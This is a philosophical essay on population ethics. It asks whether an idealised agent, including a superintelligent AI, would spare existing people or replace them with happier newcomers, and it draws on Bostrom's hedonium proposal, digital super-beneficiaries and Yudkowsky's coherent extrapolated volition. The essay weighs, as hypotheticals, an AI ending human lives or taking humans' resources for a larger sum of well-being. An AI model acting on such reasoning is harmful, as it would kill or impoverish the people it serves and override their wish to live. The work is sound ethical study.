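A constraint that a large enough gain can override works arithmetically like a very large *w*. If the agent may kill only when the net gain in well-being is more than a million units per victim, it may choose Replace once there are 166,676 newcomers, just as it would if each wish were worth a million units. McMahan's reassurance about practice doesn't settle the test cases either, since an imaginary example can include any number of newcomers.

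The constraint still has two advantages over giving the wish to live a large weight. Creating someone who will one day die wanting more life doesn't violate it, so it doesn't lead to antinatalism. The constraint also explains why killing can be wrong when very little well-being is at stake. Suppose a man has only a day to live and will spend it lying in bed. His interest in that day is tiny, and he may not care much about it, yet killing him without his consent seems seriously wrong. McMahan explains this by the respect others owe him as an autonomous person.

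If the constraint rests on autonomy, someone who wants to die and asks for help may release others from it. Wanting to go on living counts as a refusal, even if the wish is mild. The four people in Remove would therefore have the same protection whether they were desperate to live or only slightly preferred it. This is closer to how most people think about murder than weighing wishes is.

### Whether the constraint binds an idealised agent

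A constraint against killing does not apply to an observer who only ranks outcomes, because she kills nobody. So even if she makes no mistakes, her preference for Replace is poor evidence that an agent should bring it about.

An ideal agent would not need the habits that Hare recommended, because they are for human beings, who miscalculate and favour themselves. A defender of Replace might say the same of all constraints, but McMahan's depends on the victim's moral status. It would bind even a fully informed agent, because the ten would still be persons who had not agreed to die.

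As in the lightning case, the constraint gives the agent no reason to save people who would otherwise die. Suppose the ten need a medicine to survive, and the agent can use the ingredients either to make it or to create newcomers. The choice then depends only on the weights. With *w* at 100, creating 26 newcomers would be enough to justify withholding the medicine, though the constraint might forbid killing the ten to create 100,000.

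McMahan notes that whether an agent kills or lets die depends on what would have happened if it had not intervened. For a powerful enough agent, that may be unclear. If it runs the farms, hospitals and power stations, people live or die according to what it allocates each day, so no option obviously counts as not intervening.

Commenters on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), debate a similar problem. One proposes that a powerful AI should follow a rule against doing harm that always permits inaction. Another replies that an all-knowing agent might foresee some harm from every option, including inaction, so a ban on all harm would leave it no permissible choice. The same commenter adds that a designer who leaves out a safety feature is partly responsible for the resulting accidents, though not guilty of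 murder or manslaughter.

A constraint against killing is narrower than a ban on all harm, so an all-knowing agent could usually obey it. But as the designer example shows, an agent that controlled everything people need could end their lives without attacking anyone. To protect them, the agent would also need a duty to leave them enough to live on.

### Reserving a share for existing people

In his book, Bostrom considers a proposal to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and instruct it to do whatever is morally right. If hedonistic utilitarianism were true, the AI might convert all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die.

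Bostrom would prefer to set aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, for humans, other animals and their descendants. The AI could still turn about a hundred billion other galaxies into hedonium and achieve what he calls a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)". He admits that this preference does not give lexical priority to acting permissibly, but thinks it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

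The mathematician Olle Häggström, who quotes the proposal in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), disagrees. He thinks the other galaxies are irrelevant because the choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way. There, Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings in the preserve over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. To justify that by adding up well-being, an agent would have to give each being in the preserve more than 10²¹ times the weight of each of the others. Häggström compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but denies that acting on it gives great weight to morality.

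A commenter on *Superintelligence 24* finds Häggström's position inhuman, and suggests that if the universe is infinite, a finite gain in the Milky Way might make no moral difference. Another replies that by the same reasoning no finite act would matter. That reply seems right, and the reasoning would make killing the ten matter as little as sparing them.

Häggström is right that a theory that only adds up well-being cannot excuse a large loss by pointing to an even larger total. But reserving some resources for existing people can still change the result when the agent gives their wish to live some weight. Suppose the agent has enough resources for a million newcomers with 60 units each. If keeping the ten meant creating no newcomers, *w* would have to exceed 5,999,950 for Keep to be the better option. If instead the ten use only what would support 20 newcomers, the agent can keep them and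 create the other 999,980. It gives up the 1,200 units that 20 more newcomers would have had and gains 500 for the ten, so a *w* above 70 is enough.

A reservation therefore removes the conflict when existing people need little, the rest of the resources can go to others, and the wish to live outweighs what their share could otherwise have produced. If that share could support 30 newcomers, a *w* of 100 would no longer be enough. On the total view, which gives the wish no weight, a reservation fails whenever somebody else could use the share even slightly better.

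The wish to go on existing also supports a much smaller preserve than Bostrom's. Existing people could live very long lives with far less than a galaxy. Most of the beings who would ever live in the Milky Way preserve don't exist yet, and they have no stronger claim to be created than the beings who would exist if the AI converted the galaxy to hedonium. Existing people may want to have descendants, but the agent would have to weigh that wish separately.

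Some moral views would conflict even if their holders did not compete for resources. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 24* imagines one morality in which noble struggle is good, even when it creates more suffering than happiness, and another in which suffering is simply bad. A negative utilitarian would object to the struggle even if it happened in a distant galaxy. An agent that wanted the highest average well-being at each moment would similarly object to a separate world of moderately happy people, because their existence would lower the average wherever they lived.

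### Beings who gain more from the same resources

Reserving even a small share of resources becomes harder to defend if others could make far better use of them. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that conscious AI systems might be able to. They define a super-beneficiary as a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require all of those sacrifices.

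Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways in which such beings might arise. Digital minds might be cheap to copy and run. In one of the paper's examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. Engineers could also design them to feel longer and more intense pleasure than humans evolved to feel. They might also have preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a preference that someone press a red button at least once.

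That would be 120 months of life for each human month. If each month contained as much well-being as a human month, the resources that give the ten people a total of 500 units in Keep could give digital newcomers 60,000. The agent would then choose Keep only if *w* were above 5,950, or above 2,950 if it gave the newcomers' well-being half weight. If these beings are possible, McMahan has less reason to hope that replacement would never be justified in practice.

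*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the original paper fails to distinguish individual from collective outweighing. One being might gain more from a resource than any human could, or a great many beings might gain ordinary amounts. An agent that adds up well-being can ignore the difference, but it matters to an agent that compares people's claims one at a time and never adds them together. As long as *w* is above 10, each of the ten has more to lose than any newcomer with 60 units has to gain, so this second agent chooses Keep however many newcomers there are. Comparing claims this way solves the problem of numbers without lexical priority. But it does not protect the ten against a single being that would gain 10,000 units, and it gives the agent no reason to save five people rather than one.

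A digital mind might also have a stronger wish to live than any human does, but it is hard to say what this means. Shulman and Bostrom point out that in the standard theory of choice, multiplying all of someone's utilities by the same positive number changes none of her decisions. Her choices can therefore show how much she wants to live compared with other things she wants, but not how her wish compares with somebody else's. Giving everyone's preferences equal influence would stop any being from claiming more by wanting more, but a system as simple as a digital thermostat might then have as much say as a person. The difficulty of comparing wishes also affects the human cases, since nobody could discover that *w* is 100 by watching how the ten behave.

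Discounting new lives would give humans some protection against the creation of super-beneficiaries at their expense. As on presentism, much of that protection would end once those beings existed. Shulman and Bostrom note that existing digital minds could benefit from running faster, which might give them thousands of years of experience in a calendar year. This gain matters even on person-affecting views, because those minds already exist. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* adds that, on views where adding happy people is not good, the decision to create such minds depends partly on whether existing people would benefit. An agent that wanted to protect existing people would have to consider the claims new beings would have once they existed before creating any.

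A constraint against killing might not be enough either. Shulman and Bostrom argue that even if everyone obeyed it, super-beneficiaries could have stronger claims than humans to state aid and scarce resources. Competition from cheap digital workers could also push wages below what a human needs to survive. People might then die without anyone killing them, because they had no income and others had a stronger claim to help.

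Digital minds could be replaced too. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour deleting old minds and running newer, more productive ones on the same hardware. If those minds wanted to go on existing, an agent that gave weight to people's wish to live would have to give weight to theirs. A mind that had 5 units of well-being before it was deleted against its will would add 5 − *w* to the total, so a large *w* would count heavily against a world of rapid turnover, however happy each mind was while it existed.

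The wiki entry *Super-beneficiaries* mentions hedging against moral error as a reason not to give such beings everything. This is a good reason for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, and it may be the best defence of Bostrom's preserve. An idealised agent would not need to hedge if it knew the correct theory. If it knew only the non-moral facts, it could still be unsure how much the wish to live matters, and it might keep the ten because killing them could be a terrible wrong and sparing them would sacrifice little.

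That reason weakens as keeping people alive takes more resources from others. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if digital minds multiply until resources run short, their claims to support could be "effectively insatiable". An agent that reconsidered the humans' share whenever more minds appeared would eventually be unable to justify it. To honour the wish reliably, the agent would have to treat the humans as entitled to their share, even when others could use it much better.

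## Whether indifference to adding people fits with keeping existing people alive

An agent that doesn't care whether someone comes into existence may have to give up a great deal to keep her alive once she exists, if it guarantees people a lasting share of resources. Broome argues that neutrality about adding people cannot be part of a coherent account of which outcomes are better. He rejects it reluctantly, because he shares the intuition that adding people is neutral.

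### Three outcomes that cannot all be equal

In outcome A, ten people each have 50 units of lifetime well-being. Outcome B adds an eleventh person with 30 units. Outcome C is the same as B, except that the eleventh person has 60.

Neutrality implies that neither B nor C is better or worse than A. Suppose this means that B and C are each exactly as good as A. Then B is exactly as good as C. But C is clearly better than B, since the eleventh person has 30 more units and everyone else has the same number.

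So there can be at most one level of well-being at which adding a person is exactly neutral. If that level is 30, adding someone at 60 makes the world better and adding someone at 20 makes it worse. But people usually think that adding a person is neutral across a wide range of good lives. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* points out that *Weighing Lives* leaves open whether this range has an upper limit. If it does, there is a reason, for their own sake, to create people whose lives would be better than that limit.

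Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, tests a rule that seems to capture the intuition. When one outcome contains everyone in another plus extra people with good lives, the rule compares the two only by how well off the people who exist in both would be. Broome applies it to a couple with one child who are considering a second. The parents have 4 units of wellbeing each whatever they do.

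| | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|
| Two children, unequal | 6 | 1 |
| One child | 5 | none |
| Two children, equal | 4 | 4 |

The unequal family is better than the one-child family, because the first child has 6 units instead of 5. The one-child family is better than the equal family, because the first child has 5 instead of 4. But the equal family is better than the unequal one, because the same four people exist in both and the equal family has more well-being and shares it more fairly. The rule therefore ranks the options in a circle. Broome thinks parents who faced all three might not know what to do.

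### Neutrality that cancels harms

Someone who wants to keep a neutral range can say that A is not comparable in value with B or C. Broome illustrates incomparability with Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother in France and joining the Free French Forces in Britain. The two options might realise such different values that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. If A is incomparable with both B and C, C can still be better than B, and the contradiction disappears.

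Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because adding a person can cancel out a harm to someone else. Take a fourth outcome, D, in which the eleventh person has 60 units but one of the original ten has only 40. D is better than B, because one person loses 10 units, another gains 30, and the worst-off person has 40 instead of 30. If A were better than D, A would also be better than B, which neutrality rules out. So D is not worse than A. Yet D differs from A only in that one person has lost 10 units, which is bad, and an eleventh person has been added, which is supposed to be neutral. Together, these changes should make D worse than A.

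In the same way, the deaths in Replace can fail to make it worse than Keep. The agent can make the neutral range precise with the critical-level theory, which subtracts *k* units for each life, and call an outcome better only if it scores higher for every *k* in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 80, Replace is 100 units ahead of Keep when *k* is 0 and 700 units behind when *k* is 80, so neither is better. The ten deaths would clearly be bad if nobody took the dead people's places, but with ten happy newcomers, Replace is no longer worse than Keep.

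Subtracting 100 units for each thwarted wish makes Keep better again, but only if there are fewer than 26 newcomers. With 26 or more, the two options are incomparable, and the agent loses its reason not to replace the ten. It is still never obliged to replace them, because each newcomer's 60 units lie inside the neutral range, so no number of newcomers makes Replace better.

Global warming is Broome's main practical example. He expects it to kill tens of millions of people and to change how many people ever live, though he doesn't predict whether that number will rise or fall. If the change in population is neutral in the greedy sense, it could cancel the badness of the deaths, and global warming would probably be neutral. Broome thinks this is absurd. But he admits that giving up neutrality is almost as uncomfortable, because the value of the extra or missing people could then outweigh everything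 else at stake, and nobody has a settled theory of what that value is.

### Scarce resources do not explain the difference

Combining scarcity with neutrality does not answer Broome's challenge, which inspired Remove, that existing people use up resources just as newcomers do.

In Remove, each of the four people who die would have got 50 units from resources that bring the survivors 60. Similarly, a possible newcomer might get 50 units from resources that would bring others 60. On the total view, creating the newcomer or keeping the existing person lowers the total by 10 units. A neutral agent ignores the newcomer's own 50 units, so it counts creating her as a loss of 60. It therefore has a stronger reason not to create her, but it still counts keeping the existing person as a loss of 10. The agent has a reason to keep the existing person only if something else counts in her favour, such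 as a wish to live that is worth more than 10 units.

### What consistent choice requires

Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose preferences among outcomes and gambles meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. An agent that breaks these conditions may be open to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that leaves it with what it had at the start and less money. Parents who ranked Broome's three families in a circle might pay a little for each change of plan and end up with their original plan.

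The result leaves open what the utility function should value, so it doesn't support the total view. It can look as if it does, partly because "utility function" sounds like "utilitarianism". An agent could, for example, add up future well-being and subtract 100 units for each person it kills against her will. Keep would then be worth 500, Remove 140 and Replace −400. This agent treats ending a life very differently from not starting one, and no money pump works against it. The case for the total view therefore has to be a moral one, since an agent can be consistent without accepting it.

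This answers the objection that sparing the ten is irrational, but it doesn't solve the problem with neutrality. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so no two outcomes, including A and B, can be incomparable. If A, B and C get the same number, the agent is indifferent between giving the eleventh person 30 units and giving her 60. An agent with a utility function can therefore value birth and death differently, but if it also cares how well people's lives go, it can't be neutral about a whole range of new lives.

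### Giving less weight to the better off

Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, distinguish theories that add up a separate contribution from each life from theories that do not. One theory in the second group is rank-discounted utilitarianism. An online proposal under the name "ordered discounted utility" has the same form. It lines up everyone who ever lives from the worst off to the best off and gives each person less weight than the one before:

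V = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Here u₁ is the lowest lifetime well-being, u₂ the next lowest, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ were 1, this would be the total view. The results in the test cases depend on γ.

| γ | Keep | Replace | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 586 | 397 | 537 |
| 0.99 | 861 | 901 | 888 |
| 1 (total view) | 900 | 1,000 | 940 |

With γ at 0.9, Keep ranks first even though the wish to live has no weight. It did not rank first on the total view, on either average view or with a critical level. People whose lives stop at 40 units are the worst off, so their losses count most. Newcomers at 60 units come after them in the order from worst off to best off, and each counts for less than the one before. Even an unlimited number of these newcomers would raise Replace only to about 470, so the theory also avoids the problem of numbers.

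However, it is not neutral about adding people. With γ at 0.9, A is worth about 326, B about 323 and C about 347, so adding the eleventh person makes the world slightly worse if they have 30 units and better if they have 60. Adding them is neutral only at a single level, a little under 33 units. That level would change if the original ten were better or worse off, and Broome says a neutral level may vary in this way.

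The theory also makes the value of a new life depend on people unconnected to it. Suppose a trillion people in a lost civilisation had 1,000 units each. At the same γ, adding a child with 60 units would lower the value of the world by 940, because the child would push all those people one place down the line. The agent could leave out everyone it cannot affect, but nothing in the theory justifies doing so.

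The theory also implies that adding one miserable person can be better than adding ten people whose lives are just worth living. If ten people have 90 units each, adding one person at −10 leaves a value of about 518, while adding ten people with 1 unit each leaves about 211. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion, and many regard it as a strong reason to reject any theory that implies it.

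### Adding people first and removing others later

A theory that protects the ten from Replace may not protect them if the replacement happens in two steps. First, the agent creates ten newcomers who will have 1 unit each, leaving no one worse off. Later it ends the lives of the original ten and gives their resources to the newcomers, who then have 60 units each.

An agent that is neutral about adding people has no objection to creating the newcomers. Once they exist, it counts their well-being, as presentism does. Ending the ten lives then loses 500 units of well-being and gains 590, so the agent ends them, although it would have refused to bring about the same result in one step.

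Giving weight to the wish to live protects existing people only up to a point. If each thwarted wish counts as a loss of 100 units, the second step loses 1,500 units, more than the 590 that ten newcomers gain. But 26 newcomers would gain 1,534, enough to outweigh the loss. On a view that ignores possible people, no number of newcomers could have justified replacing everyone in a single step. Splitting the replacement into two steps makes that absolute protection depend on how much weight the wish to live gets.

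If the agent knows that creating the newcomers will lead it to kill the ten, it can avoid the trap by counting those deaths as a reason not to create the newcomers. This works as long as the agent controls both steps. If somebody else has already created the newcomers, the agent can no longer avoid the trap this way.

Rank-discounting has the same weakness, even though it ranks whole histories. With γ at 0.9, creating ten people at 1 unit lowers the value of the world from 586 to 211, so the agent would never do it. But if someone else created them, and the agent could then only leave things as they were or complete the replacement, completing it would raise the value from 211 to 397. The existing people's survival would therefore depend on nobody else creating the new ones.

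A similar two-step argument supports the total view. It begins with a small, very happy population, adds people with worse but good lives, and then divides everything equally. If each round is an improvement, enough rounds lead to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, which must be better than the happy population at the start. One can resist this argument by judging each addition by what it will lead to. Someone might think that the rich should share with a poorer population if it existed, and oppose creating it for that reason. The value of adding people then depends on what their existence will later require, which seems reasonable, since an agent that creates people takes on duties to them.

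### Indifferent beforehand, bound afterwards

The simplest version of this change of attitude is harmless. Suppose the agent doesn't care whether Sally comes into existence, but will refuse to kill her if she does and wants to go on living. There are three possible histories: Sally never exists, she lives a full life, or she exists and the agent kills her. The agent ranks the first two equally and the third below them.

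An agent can be indifferent to creating Sally and still prefer to keep her alive once she exists, provided it cares about whole histories and not only about who is alive at the end. These preferences can look inconsistent because Sally is absent at the end both if she never exists and if the agent kills her, but in Broome's terms she belongs to the timeless population only in the second case. Nobody can run a money pump on these preferences either, because once Sally has existed, nobody can bring back the history in which she never did.

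A problem arises if the agent's attitude to how well Sally's life will go also changes over time. Suppose it plans to create her tomorrow and has a store of food that would give her 60 units instead of 30. Today it cares only about the ten people who already exist, so when a trader offers them 1 unit for the food, it accepts. Tomorrow, once Sally exists, it is willing to give up almost 30 units to get the food back, so it accepts the trader's offer to return it for 20. Sally ends up with the food she would have had without the trades, but the ten are 19 units worse off.

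Broome raises a related problem about discounting future well-being, which would make population effects in the distant future matter less. If the discount rate applied to all of history, the killing of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars would have been far worse than the killing of millions in the Second World War. Most people who discount would refuse to apply the rate to the past. What they count as better then depends on the date, so someone could do what she ought to do while knowing that she ought to undo it later. The same is true of an agent that values Sally's well-being only from the day she begins to exist.

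The remedy is to care from the start about the life Sally will have if she exists, without caring whether she exists. Broome thinks ordinary intuition already works this way. If a couple can choose among A, B and C, they may choose A or C, but they should not choose B, because their child would have 30 units when she could have had 60. If C is not available, they may choose either A or B. Whether B is acceptable therefore depends on which other options they have.

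A trader could still try to exploit this before any plan is carried out. Suppose the agent plans for C, and the trader offers it a small gift to switch to A. It may accept, since neither is better. Another small gift persuades it to switch from A to B. It prefers C to B by 30 units, so it will then pay a good deal to return to C. An agent that considers each offer in isolation loses almost 30 units this way. An agent that remembers giving up C can avoid the loss by refusing to switch to B, although such agents are usually criticised for letting their choices depend on history.

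### People created with very strong wishes

Memory gives no protection against someone who actually creates new people. Suppose the wish to live counts for 100 units in each of the original ten, and somebody creates two people whose wishes count for 1,000 units each. The two can survive only if they get everything the ten need. Letting the ten die means a loss of 1,500 units, made up of 500 in well-being and 1,000 in thwarted wishes, while letting the two die means a loss of at least 2,000. The agent therefore has to sacrifice the ten, although a day earlier it had no reason to want the two to exist.

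If the agent foresees this, it will try to prevent it. The plan is a loss of 1,500 units for the people who exist beforehand, so the agent should be willing to give up nearly that much to stop it, and the creator could demand that as a ransom. An agent whose neutrality is greedy may be even worse off, because the arrival of two people with good lives could cancel the harm to the ten and leave the agent with no reason to prevent the plan.

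This is a weakness, but it isn't an inconsistency. Anyone who cares about other people is open to threats against them, and a parent who pays a kidnapper can have coherent preferences. An agent that holds the total view would also hand over the resources if someone created beings who gained enough from them. But it would regard the result as an improvement, whereas an agent that is neutral about adding people would wish the beings had never existed.

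The agent could reduce the gains from exploitation by deciding in advance that whoever creates people must provide for them out of their own share. That works until the creator has nothing left. Enforcing the rule then means letting the new people die for something they didn't do. Giving every person's wish the same weight would remove the advantage of extreme wishes, but not of larger numbers. 16 newcomers with wishes of ordinary strength would outweigh the ten by 100 units, even without counting the newcomers' well-being.

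The agent, by contrast, has an incentive to create people who won't mind dying, since they will limit its later choices less. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that it will some day need to end the life of a person it creates. If she has a wish to live worth 100 units, creating her carries an expected loss of 10 units that creating an indifferent person would not. An agent that honoured every existing wish to live could therefore, over several generations, fill the world with people who had no such wish. It would never have thwarted anyone, but an attachment to life would have disappeared because respecting it limited the agent's choices.

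### Whether people are in fact neutral

Broome treats neutrality as our most common intuition about adding people. Psychologists and economists have since asked people directly, and most of the answers do not fit neutrality.

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were neutral, at 0 on a scale from −100 to +100. Participants then rated how much better or worse the world would be with one more person, from 1 ("much worse") through 4 ("equally good") to 7 ("much better"). Each participant rated the addition of an extremely happy person (+100) and of an extremely unhappy one (−100).

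The average rating was 5.06 for the happy newcomer and 3.08 for the unhappy one. Participants who were neutral about adding happy people would have rated the happy newcomer 4. The researchers had also expected people to object to the unhappy newcomer more strongly than they welcomed the happy one, but the two effects were about the same size. Participants rated adding a person with a neutral life slightly positively, at 4.23.

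In a second experiment, each of the 369 participants saw only one version of the main question. Some imagined adding a person to an empty world, and others to a world of ten billion neutral people.

| Average rating (4 = equally good) | Happy newcomer | Unhappy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Empty world | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| World of ten billion | 4.74 | 3.14 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of participants answered that the question made no sense or that they didn't know. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may have reacted more strongly to the empty world because they care about average happiness, which one person sets in an empty world but barely changes in a world of ten billion. They also point out that the happy newcomer was far happier than everyone already there, so people might react differently to a newcomer who was only as happy as the rest.

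We can't tell from the averages how many people are neutral. A mean of 4.74 could result from everyone thinking a happy newcomer made the crowded world a little better, or from 60 per cent choosing "equally good" and the others averaging 5.85. So the experiment is good evidence that neutrality isn't universal, but weaker evidence that it is rare.

In another experiment by the same team, with 789 participants, one group compared two equally happy civilisations, one ten times larger than the other. They were told that neither lacked resources or space. A rating above 4 meant a preference for the larger civilisation. The average rating was 5.12 for 1,000 versus 10,000 people, 4.33 for one million versus ten million, and 3.71 for one billion versus ten billion. These participants cared about the number of people, but they did not want as many happy people as possible. Some mentioned overcrowding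 in their comments, so they may not have fully accepted that space was plentiful.

Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, used a more ordinary case, a couple with two children deciding whether to have a third. Participants read a list of possible facts and said whether each counted for having the child, against it or neither way. Nearly three-quarters thought an especially happy life for the child would count in favour and an especially unhappy one against. According to Caviola and colleagues, only 15 per cent thought the unhappy life mattered and the happy one did not.

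Answers to that question are harder to interpret than answers to the one about neutral worlds. A happy child might bring joy to her parents and siblings, and the couple might be hesitating because they fear that a third child would be ill. Learning that she will be happy would remove that fear, even if her happiness were not itself a reason to have her. Participants who thought this way would probably have said that it counted in favour, since they had only three answers to choose from. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics* has a similar worry about the work of Caviola and colleagues. The commenter found it very hard to get people to consider only the person who would exist and not her parents or society.

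The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, asked two reviewers to assess that work. Reinstein, who summarises their reports, calls the work a strong start but wants more surveys, in more countries and with different wording. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, has only "weak confidence" that people reject neutrality, because he expects their judgements to depend on which other populations are possible. Broome's couple, for example, may choose B only when C is unavailable, and an experiment that offers a single comparison could not detect that pattern. The other reviewer doubts that people have meaningful views about choices between populations, and notes that in one experiment fewer than half the participants recognised that two populations had the same total happiness. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none.

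People may also think that a happy new person improves the world without thinking that anyone ought to create her. *The sequence argument against the procreation asymmetry* (2024) discusses Chappell's observation that most people see no obligation to create happy people, although it seems plausible that there is some reason to. Broome suggests that part of the intuition of neutrality might still hold as a view about responsibility. A couple may do nothing wrong by remaining childless, even if having a child would make the world better.

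An agent that accepted this could agree that ten happy newcomers would be a good thing but deny any duty to create them. If it spared the ten, its reason would be a constraint against killing, and its indifference to the number of people would play no part.

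## Whether the wish to go on existing survives idealisation

An agent might spare people simply because they want to live. But people sometimes want things because of a mistake, so the agent may also have to ask what they would want if they knew more. Idealisation can therefore apply to the agent or to the people whose wishes it considers, and either can happen without the other. An agent that makes no mistakes might follow the wishes people actually have. A fallible doctor might try to work out what an unconscious patient would want if she could see her test results.

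### The ideal observer and the archangel

The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine them at once, including what each person's experiences are like. It has no special interest in particular people and no love or hatred for them. It is consistent and, in other respects, normal.

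Such an observer would know exactly how much the ten want to live and how happy the newcomers would be, but Firth's description doesn't specify which should matter more to it. The observer would probably disapprove of Replace if being normal includes the usual horror at killing, but it might approve if its lack of emotion towards particular people removes that horror. Firth's theory requires all ideal observers to react alike, and Richard Brandt objected that two observers could have every feature Firth lists and still disagree.

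In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare describes an "archangel", a being with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. It imagines being each person its choice affects, with that person's preferences. Hare argues that anyone who fully grasps another person's preference forms an equally strong preference about what should happen if she were in that person's position. The archangel weighs all these preferences as if they were its own, and so it reasons as a preference utilitarian.

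For each of the ten, the archangel forms a preference against dying. How it treats the newcomers depends on whether it should also imagine being someone who will exist only if it creates her. Hare thought it should, arguing that we are glad our parents did not prevent our existence, and that we should do for others what we are glad others did for us. An archangel that follows this reasoning will choose Replace if there are enough happy newcomers, but one that imagines being only those people who will exist whatever it does will choose Keep over Replace.

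### What a fully informed person would want for herself

Full-information accounts idealise the person whose good is being assessed. In Peter Railton's version, something is good for a person if she would want her actual self to want it, were she to have full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and make no errors of reasoning. The account refers to her actual self because her idealised self has different needs. Her fully informed self would have no use for a library, for example, but might want her actual self to visit one.

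On this account, living on is good for each of the ten if her informed self would want her to. The account gives the agent no way to weigh that good against the newcomers' 600 units, or to decide whether to consult the newcomers, who never exist in Keep. The agent could ask what they would want for themselves if they existed, but it would still have to decide whether their answer should count, which is the question the account was supposed to help with.

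David Sobel (1994) doubts that anyone could have the knowledge these accounts require. Some lives are hard to understand without living them, and living one changes what it is like to live another. Sobel's example is an Amish person who does not know what other ways of life are like. Someone who remembers living in a city can't have that person's experience. The informed self could forget each life before trying the next, but to compare them she would have to remember them all, and those memories might not lead to a single verdict.

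Sobel also raises the worry that a fully informed person might think of life as her ordinary self much as we think of a future in which brain damage has destroyed most of our abilities. Some people would rather die than live like that. So the informed self might want her ordinary self to die, even though the ordinary self enjoys her life.

Connie Rosati (1995) argues that what a person can appreciate depends on her character. To appreciate every life she might lead, her informed self would need traits that the actual person lacks, some of which might conflict. A timid person would have to know what adventure is like for someone bold. The more the informed self changes to understand every life, the less reason the actual person has to treat her as an authority on what to want.

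Information still matters despite these objections. If one of the ten wants to die only because she wrongly believes she has a painful disease, the agent should correct the mistake. But the objections count against idealising someone so far that her adviser becomes a stranger to her, because a stranger's opinion that she would be better off dead is a poor reason to kill her if she wants to live.

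Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* leans towards counting idealised preferences, but says that there is no single way to idealise them and that different procedures may give very different results. It recommends choosing a plausible procedure anyway. In the test cases, the result could then depend on the order in which the ten learn things. Someone who studies arguments against fearing death before she meets her first grandchild might end up with a weaker wish to live than if she had met the child first.

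### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applies idealisation to the whole of humanity. He proposes that a superintelligent AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would then act where those wishes agree.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Extrapolation means working out what Fred would want if he knew more and reasoned better, which here is box B. In a harder example, Fred wants to kill Steve. He believes that his motive is to protect other people from Steve, and that hatred never justifies killing. In fact he hates Steve, and he would be horrified by the plan if he had less hatred. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing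 out of Fred's extrapolated wishes.

A wish to live could be like Fred's request for box A, which he would drop once he learned one fact, or like the desire for the diamond that led him to make the request, which he would still have after learning it. Most people's wish to live seems closer to the desire for the diamond.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wish to them today. He distrusts positive instructions from very distant selves but is more willing to accept their warnings. Suppose people's unimaginably advanced future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can understand today. He thinks this might be a bad reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

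He treats conflicts between people in a similar way. A weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. Preventing something should also require less agreement than making something specific happen. While revising the essay, he came to think humanity might choose these rules later, and no longer wanted to fix them all in the AI's starting procedure.

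Rules like these would give Keep a large advantage. If all ten still want to live after extrapolation, nobody whose wishes count wants Replace. In Remove, each of the six survivors may want an extra 40 units of well-being, but four people strongly object to dying, and objections need less support. If the ten instead became convinced of the total view, most of them might favour Replace even though they would die. The agent would then have to weigh their moral views against the wishes of anyone who still wanted to live.

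Yudkowsky does not guarantee that the minority would win. He considers the objection that people have rights no majority may override, and replies that an AI could learn about such rights only from people who believe in them. He suggests that humanity might add a bill of rights later. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the outcome and stop the AI but not change its plans. Under this proposal, an existing person's wish to live has influence but not lexical priority.

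How much the wish to go on existing counts also depends on how the AI combines people's wishes. In the article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, last updated in 2023, Yudkowsky discusses a parliamentary model in which people can use most of their influence on what matters most to them. This would help anyone who cared much more about staying alive than about anything else.

But in one version of the model, each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator if negotiations fail. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives great power to anyone who sincerely wants to harm others. If one of the ten would use a one-in-ten chance of absolute power to torture the other nine, the nine might agree to almost anything to avoid that risk. Strong wishes therefore give people a fair say only if the procedure doesn't also reward threats. Yudkowsky accepts Cederborg's objection and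 rejects this starting point for negotiations.

### Whose wishes go in

Yudkowsky's procedure starts from "the wishes of those billions now in existence, including our wish to live", and so leaves out the wishes of possible people. That starting point may settle the choice between Keep and Replace before any extrapolation begins. If the agent consults only the ten, and they still want to live, it chooses Keep. If it also consults possible newcomers who want to exist just as strongly, the newcomers' wishes can outweigh those of the ten if there are enough of them, as in Hart's objection to Singer.

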